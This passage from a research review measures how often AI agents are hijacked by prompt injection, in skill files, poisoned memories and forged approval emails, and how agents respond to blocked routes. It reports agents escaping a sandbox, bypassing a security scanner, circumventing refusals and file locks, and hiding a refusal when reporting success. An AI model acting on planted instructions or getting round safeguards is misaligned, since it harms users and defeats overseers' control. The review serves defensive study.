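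Real users will fall somewhere between the two, probably closer to the second when they are busy. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the detector, which tells the user what is wrong, stopped 30 attacks, while the requests for approval stopped only 3. An agent's clumsiness protects users less as the agent gets better at clicking, but that improvement alone doesn't weaken either check. Nobody tested whether a more capable agent would find a way to act without triggering them.

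Attacks also succeeded less often when the agent had less to do. In one variation, the user asked the agent only to find the instructions and planned to carry them out personally. No attacks then succeeded against either computer-use version of Claude, and about 1% succeeded against Operator when its user approved everything. GPT-4o still did what the attacker wanted in 37% of cases, though the user had not asked it to run anything.

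### Fifty tasks from start to finish

Liao and colleagues then took the 50 cases in which attacks had succeeded most often and ran them the way a real user would. The agents started from the beginning, had to find the page themselves and could take up to 50 steps. This test included newer Claude models, and the researchers read every run to see how it ended.

In the table, an agent "attempted" the attack if it completed the attacker's goal or said it would follow the planted instructions and then failed.

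| Agent | Never reached the text | Ignored or recognised it | Attempted | Completed | Completed, as a share of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 32 | 25 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 35 | 30 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 39 | 38 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

Both kinds of incompetence nearly disappear by the bottom of the table. Sonnet 3.7 missed the planted text in 15 runs, while Opus 4.6 always found it. Sonnet 3.7 also failed at 7 of the 32 attacks it attempted, while the two newest models together failed at only 1 of 64.

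Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 both have a 50% attack success rate, but for very different reasons. The rate is the product of how often the agent reaches the text, how often it then attempts the attack, and how often it completes the attempt.

Sonnet 3.7: 35/50 × 32/35 × 25/32 = 50%

Opus 4.6: 50/50 × 25/50 × 25/25 = 50%

Of the 25 attacks that Sonnet 3.7 didn't complete, 22 failed because it got lost or couldn't do the job. Opus 4.6 also left 25 attacks incomplete, in every case because it recognised the attack and flagged it. If Sonnet 3.7 had been as competent as Opus 4.6 but no better at recognising attacks than it was, it would have completed 91% of them. Opus 4.5 came close to that combination, recognising only 3 attacks and completing 38 of 46 (83%), the highest rate in the test. An agent that was as good as Opus 4.6 at recognising attacks but only as competent as Sonnet 3.7 would have completed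 about 27%.

This is the most direct evidence that hijacked agents finish more as they become more capable, but it comes from few runs. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 61% to 89% for Sonnet 3.7 and about 87% to 100% for Opus 4.6. The Sonnet 4.5 figure is less certain than it looks in the table, because another ten of its runs stopped suddenly for no stated reason and the published outcomes add up to 47 rather than 50. If all ten had stopped mid-attack, its completion rate would be 67%, the lowest of the five.

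The five agents also didn't all attempt the same attacks. Opus 4.6 attempted only those it hadn't recognised, which may have been the ones with the most ordinary-looking goals, and such goals are often the easiest to complete. Operator also doesn't quite fit the idea that more capable agents finish more attacks. When its user approved everything, it completed 21 of the 23 attacks it attempted (91%), although it is older than most of the Claude models here and got lost in 11 runs.

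The results for one weaker model do fit the idea that less capable agents finish less of what an attacker asks. Liao and colleagues tried the same 50 cases on Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore planted instructions, this time giving it a text description of the screen. It attempted 26 of the attacks and completed 16 of those (62%). It also completed only 68% of the users' own tasks.

The choice of cases limits the result most. The researchers picked these 50 because hijacked agents of early 2025 had already completed them. The set therefore almost certainly excludes data theft through the forum or the file-sharing site, which no agent had ever completed, and the test does not show whether Opus 4.6 could carry out those thefts. The 50% rate also depends heavily on the selection. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, drew 50 of the forum cases at random and found that the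 benchmark's fixed text succeeded in 16% of them against Opus 4.6, 4% against Opus 4.8 and none against Gemini 3.5 Flash, though attacks adapted to each agent did better.

### Losing the thread

An agent can also have the skill for every step of the attacker's goal and still not finish, because it stops pursuing the goal partway. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) compared a short goal with a longer one in a simulated kitchen, where a robot was supposed to put food in the fridge. The short goal was to break a mug and an egg. The longer one was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door, with each step depending on the one before.

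The language model GPT-4o-mini controlled the robot in three roles: a planner that divided the user's task into subtasks, an actor that chose the next action, and a verifier that checked what was done. When the planted text appeared in something the robot saw, such as a notice on a counter, only the actor read it. The robot then carried out 63% of the short goal's steps on average, but only 15% of the longer goal's. When the text was in the task description, which the planner also read, the robot carried out 35% to 60% of the longer goal's steps, depending on the wording.

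Nearly every harmful action the robot attempted worked, across the different forms of attack on the short goal. Nagaraja and colleagues argue that the longer goal failed because the planner kept producing subtasks for the fridge, which drew the actor back to that task. When the goal was in the plan, the actor received its steps in order.

One failure with the short goal had a different cause. Under one wording, the robot turned to the planted goal almost at once and usually completed only half of it, because it hadn't yet looked around the kitchen and couldn't find the second object. When the wording let it work on the user's task for a while first, it saw more of the room and broke more. A more resourceful robot would presumably have searched for the second object.

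These results come from one small, old model and five runs for each combination of goal, wording and channel, so the percentages are rough. The reason for the failures may still apply to other agents. Many coding agents write a plan at the start and return to it, and a plan that the attacker hasn't altered may protect the user even when the agent is skilled. But if the agent revises its plan after reading an attacker's comment, it starts using its planning ability for the attacker.

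### The models of late 2026

The agents above are old by the standards of December 2026, and few tests of newer ones count attempts. In one that does, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra controlled a simulated robot arm through Codex. Some cases contained planted text. In one, an email giving a false limit for one of the arm's joints led the agent to change the arm's settings so that it could barely turn.

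The agents completed the planted goal in 82% to 91% of cases. They never refused or asked the user first, so they attempted it in every case, and these percentages are also the completion rates once an agent is hijacked. They are far above o1's 19% in *WASP*. But judging by the percentages, there were only 11 cases, of which each model completed 9 or 10, and some required only changing a setting.

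Sun and Zhang also ran Astra at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which changes how long the model thinks but not the model itself. With planted text, effort made no difference because Astra was already near the maximum at low effort. When the user asked for something harmful, such as drawing a banned symbol, Astra completed 50% of requests at low effort, 63% at medium and 100% at high. It refused none at any level, so the whole increase came from doing the tasks better. There were only about eight such requests, and they came from the user rather than an outsider, but this is still the cleanest available comparison of an equally willing agent at different levels of ability.

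The relation that Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 no longer holds on AgentDojo itself. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on the first try in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% against Claude Opus 5, and at most 2.2% against any model tested. These models are unlikely to fail at tasks that GPT-4o completed, so most of the fall must come from fewer hijacks. Attacks succeeded more often, in 3% to 16% of cases, when their goal stayed close to the user's own task and led to a wrong result.

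The type of goal still makes a difference for agents that work in a browser. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), attackers could revise their text up to 64 times. They succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 41% of cases when they only wanted to change the agent's answer to the user, and in 8% when they wanted it to change something in the application. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%. Both agents were probably warier of changing the application, so this is unlikely to be another case of security by incompetence. Such changes usually take more steps than giving a false answer, but they can't be very hard, because the other five agents completed between 59% and 91% of the goals that involved one.

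### A task with nothing in the way

All these tests measure how well a hijacked agent carries out a specified task that it has the means to complete. Evtimov and colleagues checked beforehand that every goal in *WASP* was achievable, and the planted text told the agent where to go. Liao and colleagues gave their agents the computer's password in the instructions, so an agent that needed administrator rights to delete a file already had them. These choices make sense for measuring whether an agent can be hijacked, since researchers could learn little about that from a failure caused by a missing password. But they remove the kind of obstacle that a resourceful agent is supposed to be good at getting past.

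Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, ran a simulation in which following the attacker took a little more initiative. The agents controlled life support for four people in a lunar habitat. Over many shifts, planted messages argued that keeping the crew alive was not the agent's job, and for most of that time they named no equipment. The agent switched off life support in 90 of the 720 valid episodes. In 70 of those 90, it did so before the messages had named anything to switch off, so it had worked out for itself what the attacker wanted done.

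The agents were much less steady in carrying out the attack. In 45 of the 90 episodes they switched life support back on at least once, and in 26 of these they later switched it off again. They interrupted the attack by returning to their original duty, as GPT-4o did in *WASP* and as the kitchen robot did. They did not lack the skill to continue, since one command was enough to cut the power.

For the same reason, Habdank's agents never had to look for a second route. They inferred an unstated step, but no step failed. An agent that completes every attack in such a test might still give up sooner when it finds a file locked than an agent that completes fewer.

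## Are more capable agents harder to hijack in the first place?

The completion rate matters only after planted text has diverted an agent. If developers make agents harder to fool faster than they make them better at finishing an attacker's task, the expected loss falls even though each hijack is more dangerous.

### Obedience

More capable models might instead be easier to hijack. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed web pages. Text planted in the pages got it to send out data in 88% of 480 runs. The researchers argue that more capable models could do worse, because such models follow instructions more closely (including planted ones), use tools more reliably and are better able to carry out attacks that take several steps.

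The only model tested was the small Qwen2.5 7B, so the results don't show whether more capable agents are harder to hijack. One result supports the point about several steps. When the planted text asked for the secret in four separate pieces, the share of runs that sent anything fell from 99% to 77%. A more capable model would probably have coped better, but that would be a gain in completing the attack, which the last section covered.

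The point about obedience is weaker, because an agent receives instructions from several sources. A perfectly obedient model would also obey its developer's instruction to ignore commands in web pages. When Lan and colleagues added such an instruction, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 67% in the configuration they tried. An agent's vulnerability depends on which source it follows when instructions conflict, and developers can train a model to prioritize some sources over others.

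Making a model larger does not by itself ensure that it follows the developer's instructions over an attacker's. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger. One winning entry told the model to ignore any instructions in the text that followed, then gave it text containing an instruction. Larger models did better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. Most of the models had been trained only to predict text, so the result suggests how size affects models that have not been trained to resist such instructions.

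### Thirteen models under attack

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of trained models, a three-week public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. In the competition, 464 people attacked 13 models in scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

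Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack. The correlation between how often attacks on a model succeeded and the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. With 13 models, a correlation that large would turn up by chance about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often (8.5% against 4.8%). Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on more capable models (0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

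These rates count only attempts in which the agent both took the harmful action and hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment test in about 53% of those. For Opus 4.5, the figures were roughly 2% and 24%. An attacker who wants a set of access keys may not care whether the user finds out afterwards. If we count only the harmful action, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, rather than seventeen times.

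The competition favoured attackers in some ways. Unlike a stranger commenting on a repository, they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed. But the agent had only one turn, so attackers could not gradually weaken its resistance over a long exchange.

Afterwards, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the original models and some newer ones. The attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The most resistant models seem to no longer have the simple weaknesses, but they still have some that nearly all models share.

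Automated attacks show a similar gap between weak and strong models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) had one language model write and revise attacks on another, using tasks from AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time against the small Qwen3-4B and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. However, stronger models also wrote more effective attacks.

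### Long jobs in a terminal

In the competition, the agent joined a conversation just before encountering the planted text. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents instead worked through whole jobs, such as fixing a program or deploying a server, by typing commands into a terminal. The study combined 40 jobs with 56 attacks and tested 19 models. A judge model counted a run as compromised if the planted text influenced what the agent did or decided, even if the attack did not finish. This measure is therefore closer to a hijack rate than most benchmarks' measures are.

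Agents were compromised in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short. The next lowest is 8.4%, for two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano.

The correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, about as weak as in the competition. Among OpenAI's models, the rates did not follow capability. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3%, three times that of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the user's job, which it finished in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Lan and colleagues predicted this kind of conscientious failure.

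The newer GPT-5.4 did better, at 12.6%. But a separate check for traces such as stolen files or altered credentials found them in 19.6% of GPT-5.4's runs, compared with 25.8% for GPT-5. The judge evidently missed some compromises, and the improvement may be smaller than it first looks.

Models that took more steps on ordinary jobs were also compromised more often, with a correlation of about 0.5. The extra chances to read planted text during a longer run don't seem to explain this, because the correlation between run length and compromise within a given model was about zero. Perhaps some other trait, such as a readiness to do whatever a job seems to require, makes certain models both work longer and comply more. The correlations across models rest on only about fifteen models each, too few to rule out chance.

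An agent's hijack rate clearly depends on its harness as well as its model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple terminal harness and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex. Only 22% worked again, though some of the rest would have failed on a second try in the original harness too.

### Attacks that look like part of the job

An agent can resist many attacks by distrusting any instruction it finds in outside text. This doesn't protect it from harmful instructions in skills, which are folders of instructions that people install to teach an agent a new kind of work. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, hid harmful lines in skill files. One was an instruction, presented as a security procedure, to encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals.

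Even with attacks this blatant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 46.3% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 15.9% and Haiku 4.5 in 8.5%, although Haiku had been the easiest of the three to hijack in the competition. OpenAI's and Google's models kept the expected order. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini complied in 68.3% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 18.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash complied in 62.2% and Gemini 3 Pro in 42.7%. Models may therefore rank differently under different kinds of attack, even within the same model family.

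With subtler lines, such as one asking the agent to back up each edited document to a server, the rate ranged from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of those runs are hard to call failures, since a company might want such backups.

Agents seem to adopt an attacker's goal more readily the closer it is to what the user wants done. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Memory*, using assistants that remember facts about their users between sessions. A planted document gets the assistant to store a false memory, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. In a later session, the assistant retrieves the memory and may act on it. The table gives the results for goals that involve actions. The last two columns count only cases in which the memory was in the model's context.

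| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it in a related task | Acted on it in an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 80% | 11% |

A remembered preference about where exports go looks like useful background when the user asks for an export, but it is easy to ignore in an unrelated task. *On Task, Off Track* found the same tendency in AgentDojo.

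Sonnet 4.6 was far better than the other models at keeping the false memory out, but when the researchers placed related false memories in its memory, it acted on 60% of them. Its resistance came mostly from not storing false memories in the first place. An agent that picks up planted text by a route its training did not cover may be nearly as easy to steer as one with no such training.

### Can the hijack rate reach zero?

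Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent working alone cannot block every attack and still do its job. Their proof takes two versions of the refund email from the first section that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department really has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has made up the approval, and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. Since the agent sees the same thing both times, it must act with the same probability *p* in both:

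chance of carrying out the attack = *p*

chance of blocking the genuine request = 1 − *p*

The two errors always add up to 1. Training can change *p*, but it can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

However intelligent the agent is, it needs more evidence to get around this limit. The proof assumes that there are two situations the agent can't tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. A signed message, the department's records or an answer from the user would let the agent distinguish them. Resourcefulness could help if the agent uses it to check claims before acting. The proof rules out perfect filtering by an agent that has only the text to go on. It doesn't establish how low the rate can go when the agent has good ways of checking.

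In their experiment, an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission to summarise messages but not to send any. Ordinary emails that asked for a reply got one in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then gave another copy of Sonnet 4.6 access to the assistant's instructions and had it write up to 45 emails for each of 150 scenarios, learning from its failures. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, most commonly by forging an earlier message from the user giving permission. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

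Training a model against one kind of attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore planted instructions, sent an unauthorised reply to 88% of emails that claimed some authority for the reply, compared with 54% for the model it was built from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have taught it to resist the wording of typical injections, which these emails did not contain.

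### What the developers report

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. A success rate means little without the attack budget, the number of tries the attacker had. The Claude figures below come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026).

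| Model | Test | Attack budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 attempts | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
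| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan injection test | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan injection test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The tests changed between releases, so the rows do not form a single trend. When two models were given the same test, the newer one did better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but described the model's overall resistance to attack as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The kind of work can matter more than the model. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding tasks, but most of those that came through a graphical interface did.

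These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic is testing its own models. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition attacks that targeted their models, so that they can improve those models. Later models may therefore do better on Gray Swan's tests than against attackers with new ideas.

Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google are scarce. VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark used to test Opus 4.5. For newer GPT models, the rates in the independent tests in the last section range from under 1% to 81%, depending on the attacker's goal and budget.

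### How far the hijack rate has to fall

By the expected-loss formula, a more capable agent is safer overall only if

new hijack rate / old hijack rate < (old completion rate / new completion rate) × (old harm / new harm)

Suppose the completion rate rises from 78% to 100%, as it did between the oldest and newest Claude models in RedTeamCUA's fifty-case test. If the harm per success stays the same, the hijack rate must fall by more than 22% for expected harm to fall. If the harm per success also triples, the hijack rate must fall to less than 26% of what it was (0.78 / 3 = 0.26).

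Most published figures are success rates, which already account for whether the agent completes the attacker's task, so a lower rate only has to offset the growth in harm per success. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, so the harm per success could have grown to 2.75 times its earlier level before the expected loss rose. The equivalent factor is about five for Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.8 on coding, and 2.8 for Gemini 3 Pro compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the competition's saved attacks.

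On these tests, training more than offsets agents' greater ability to complete a hijacked goal. One new model often brings a cut much larger than 22%, and completion can't rise above 100%. But the tests put few obstacles between the hijack and the goal, so a weak agent's completion rate is already high and has little room to grow. In the earlier example with four barriers, persistence made completion 59 times as likely, far more than any of these reductions could offset. The tests also fix the attacker's goal in advance, so they can't measure whether a more capable agent does more harm with each success.

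### Small rates, many attempts

An attacker can try again, and a small chance per attempt adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Opus 4.5's competition rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 139 attempts and about a 92% chance in 500 (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). At a tenth of that rate, 0.05%, the chance over 500 attempts is 22%.

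Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's attack success rate would rise from 4.7% after one attempt to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates are 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. This is because some scenarios are easier to break than others. The competition shows the same unevenness. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, and if each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 30 scenarios instead of the 13 they did. The 92% is therefore probably too high for an attacker who needs one particular agent to do one particular thing.

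That figure may be too low for an attacker who can learn. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The first success against such a model may take hundreds of attempts, but the attacker then has a text that works about half the time in the same scenario.

Many attackers also don't care which agent they hijack. If 10,000 agents read planted text and each has a 0.5% chance of falling for it, the attacker can expect 50 hijacks, whether or not the agents' failures are correlated. The expected number rises as agents read more. People give capable agents longer jobs and more of them, so an agent that is half as likely to fall for any one page but reads four times as many will be hijacked about twice as often.

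## What does an agent do when its first route is blocked?

Most tests of hijacked agents put few obstacles between the agent and the attacker's goal, so they can't show whether a hijacked agent would look for another route if it were blocked. Researchers know more about agents that nobody has attacked. Several studies from 2026 gave an agent an ordinary job, blocked the obvious way of doing it, and recorded what it did next. These agents were working for their users, so they may have tried harder than a hijacked agent would.

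### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it.

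In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in the fewest steps, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but it instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which ask entrants to submit their results on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

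This case partly resembles a hijack, because the model followed an instruction that came with the benchmark instead of one from the people who had set the task, and spent an hour carrying it out. Nobody wrote that instruction to deceive an agent, and a benchmark's organisers have some say in how people enter it. But an agent that works this hard on a conflicting instruction from an honest source might do the same for a dishonest one.

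In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem and tried to get other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the scanner and wrote openly, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing so on purpose. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a control that approves or blocks single actions can miss what the actions lead to together.

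After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the model to retain them better. Such forgetting could also help an attacker, because an agent that has lost track of its user's restrictions has less reason to reject a planted instruction.

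OpenAI then replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Its account describes what a persistent model can do but gives no rates, so readers can't tell how often this happens.

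### Obstacles that come without a reason

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, do give rates. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under policies like those companies use. The strictest policy limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they saw only that some commands failed.

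The researchers confirmed that 82 of the tasks could still be done under the strictest policy. On those tasks, the agents' success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time (up from 12.0% to 16.4%) or finished with a wrong solution (up from 12.8% to 15.5%). The early-stop figure probably understates how often agents gave up, because it counts only failed runs that were among the shortest tenth for their task. An agent that tried for a long time and then gave up would be counted as having a wrong solution.

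Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read every run. The policy roughly tripled the typical cost, almost always because the agent had abandoned the blocked route and built a replacement. This kept the success rate at 84% on one task, but on the other the rate fell from 90% to 29%. The operating system enforced the limits, so the replacements that worked stayed within them and showed the kind of resourcefulness that users want.

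Some of the persistence was not very resourceful. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 denied connections, compared with 1.4 denials in runs that hit the limits on administrator rights. If the same restriction caused all of a run's denied connections, the attempts after the first added little to the agent's chances. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a guard that checks agents' tool calls against rules, found similar repetition. The small model Qwen3.5-2B tried each denied action about 1.9 times when the guard gave no explanation. When the guard told agents what was missing, such as a confirmation from the user, blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that agents went on to complete properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

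The agents in *Permission Denied* could not remove the barriers. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, studied barriers that an agent could remove but perhaps shouldn't. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had the agent under test continue the work, while another language model simulated the user and the computer's replies. They tested three models in three scenarios, for 900 runs in total.

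In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. It tried to unlock the file or get around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. When one method failed, agents often tried others, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 tried six in one run. In another scenario, a website rejected the agent's login, and a colleague's login was in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's login in only 1% to 6% of runs, though in some of the other runs they never saw it. In the third scenario, the user only asked questions, but agents changed files anyway in 6% to 31% of runs.

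The high rate for locked files is hard to interpret, because someone who asks an agent to change a file might well want it unlocked. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the scenario with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then left the lock alone in all 100 runs. Kimi K3 still tried to bypass it in 13 runs, and in one of those it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

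So two of the three models had treated the lock as a fault to repair, and a sentence of explanation was enough to stop them. None of the three was reckless in general. On an overeagerness scale from 1 to 10, they averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 across all the scenarios, and about seven in ten runs got the lowest score.

### Refusals, faults and helpful advice

If agents get around obstacles because they take them for faults, the content of an error message should matter a great deal. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 43 scenarios. In each, a user asks the agent to do something, such as move a list of customers into a folder shared with another company. The agent's first tool call fails, but a second tool could produce the same result.

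The researchers varied the reason for the failure. The harness refused the call because a policy forbade the result, reported a technical fault, or gave no reason. Switching to the second tool is the right response to a fault, but after a refusal it circumvents the policy. In some runs, the error message also advised that the other tool could do the job. The researchers tested nine low-cost models in 23,056 runs.

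The table shows how often each model produced the result with the second tool. It covers the 35 scenarios with everyday requests and leaves out eight in which the request itself was improper.

| Model | After a refusal | After a fault | After a refusal with advice | After a fault with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 67% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
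| GPT-5-nano | 15% | 65% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 53% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3% | 17% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 21% | 46% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 55% | 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6% | 27% | 3% | 43% |

Without advice, every model switched tools less often after a refusal than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points. When the harness gave no reason, they switched about as often as after a fault. Agents apparently look for another route by default, and an explicit refusal makes them less likely to do so. Most obstacles that would stop a hijacked agent, such as an empty file or an outdated password, don't involve a refusal.

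One sentence of advice undid most of this restraint. In seven of the nine models, the rate of circumvention rose from between 3% and 30% to between 46% and 100%. The seriousness of the forbidden action made little difference. With advice, the models circumvented 62% of refusals meant to prevent high-risk actions, such as exporting all customer records or disabling a login safeguard, and 48% of those meant to prevent low-risk ones.

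Advice like this is common because guidance for developers recommends putting it in error messages. Lian and colleagues examined the 99 most downloaded packages of a widely used type that gives agents tools, and found such advice in the failure messages of at least 26. They also collected 403 different refusal messages that people had written for Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, and at least 62 of these suggested another way to continue. Most of the suggestions were harmless, such as editing a template instead of a file of secrets, but some appeared in refusals made for security reasons.

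The effect also appeared in real software. When a policy blocked GPT-4o-mini from moving a customer file into a shared folder, the model obeyed in all ten runs without advice, but got the file into the folder in nine of ten runs with advice. In each of those nine runs, it used a tool that neither the advice nor the policy had mentioned, then reported success to the user without mentioning the refusal. The advice seems to have worked more by suggesting that the goal was still achievable than by telling the model what to do.

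More capable models were not consistently better or worse, and circumvention did not follow price or release date. GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the six OpenAI models, circumvented 75% of refusals with advice, compared with 46% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Kimi K3 circumvented them far less often than the older Kimi K2.6. The two models that resisted the advice also recovered from fewer faults. None of the nine models had both a low circumvention rate and a high recovery rate, so a developer who trains an agent to respect refusals may also make it less useful. The study included no top models, and several of the models it tested ran with reasoning turned off.

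The results for plain refusals agree fairly well with those of Lim and Neo. Kimi K3 bypassed 18% of refusals, and in Lim and Neo's study it tried to bypass the lock in 13% of runs with a written rule. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash, which are related to the two models that obeyed Lim and Neo's rule every time, bypassed 4% and 6% of refusals. A clear prohibition therefore works most of the time, but not reliably enough to be the only protection.

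### Making a refusal hold

Lian and colleagues then tried several remedies on four of the models. A good remedy must prevent circumvention while still letting agents recover from ordinary faults. In every case below, the original error message contained advice.

| Remedy | High-risk refusals circumvented | Recovery from faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Label refusals more clearly | 44% | 77% |
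| Tell the agent not to get around refusals | 39% | 71% |
| Have a second model review each call | 7% | 9% |
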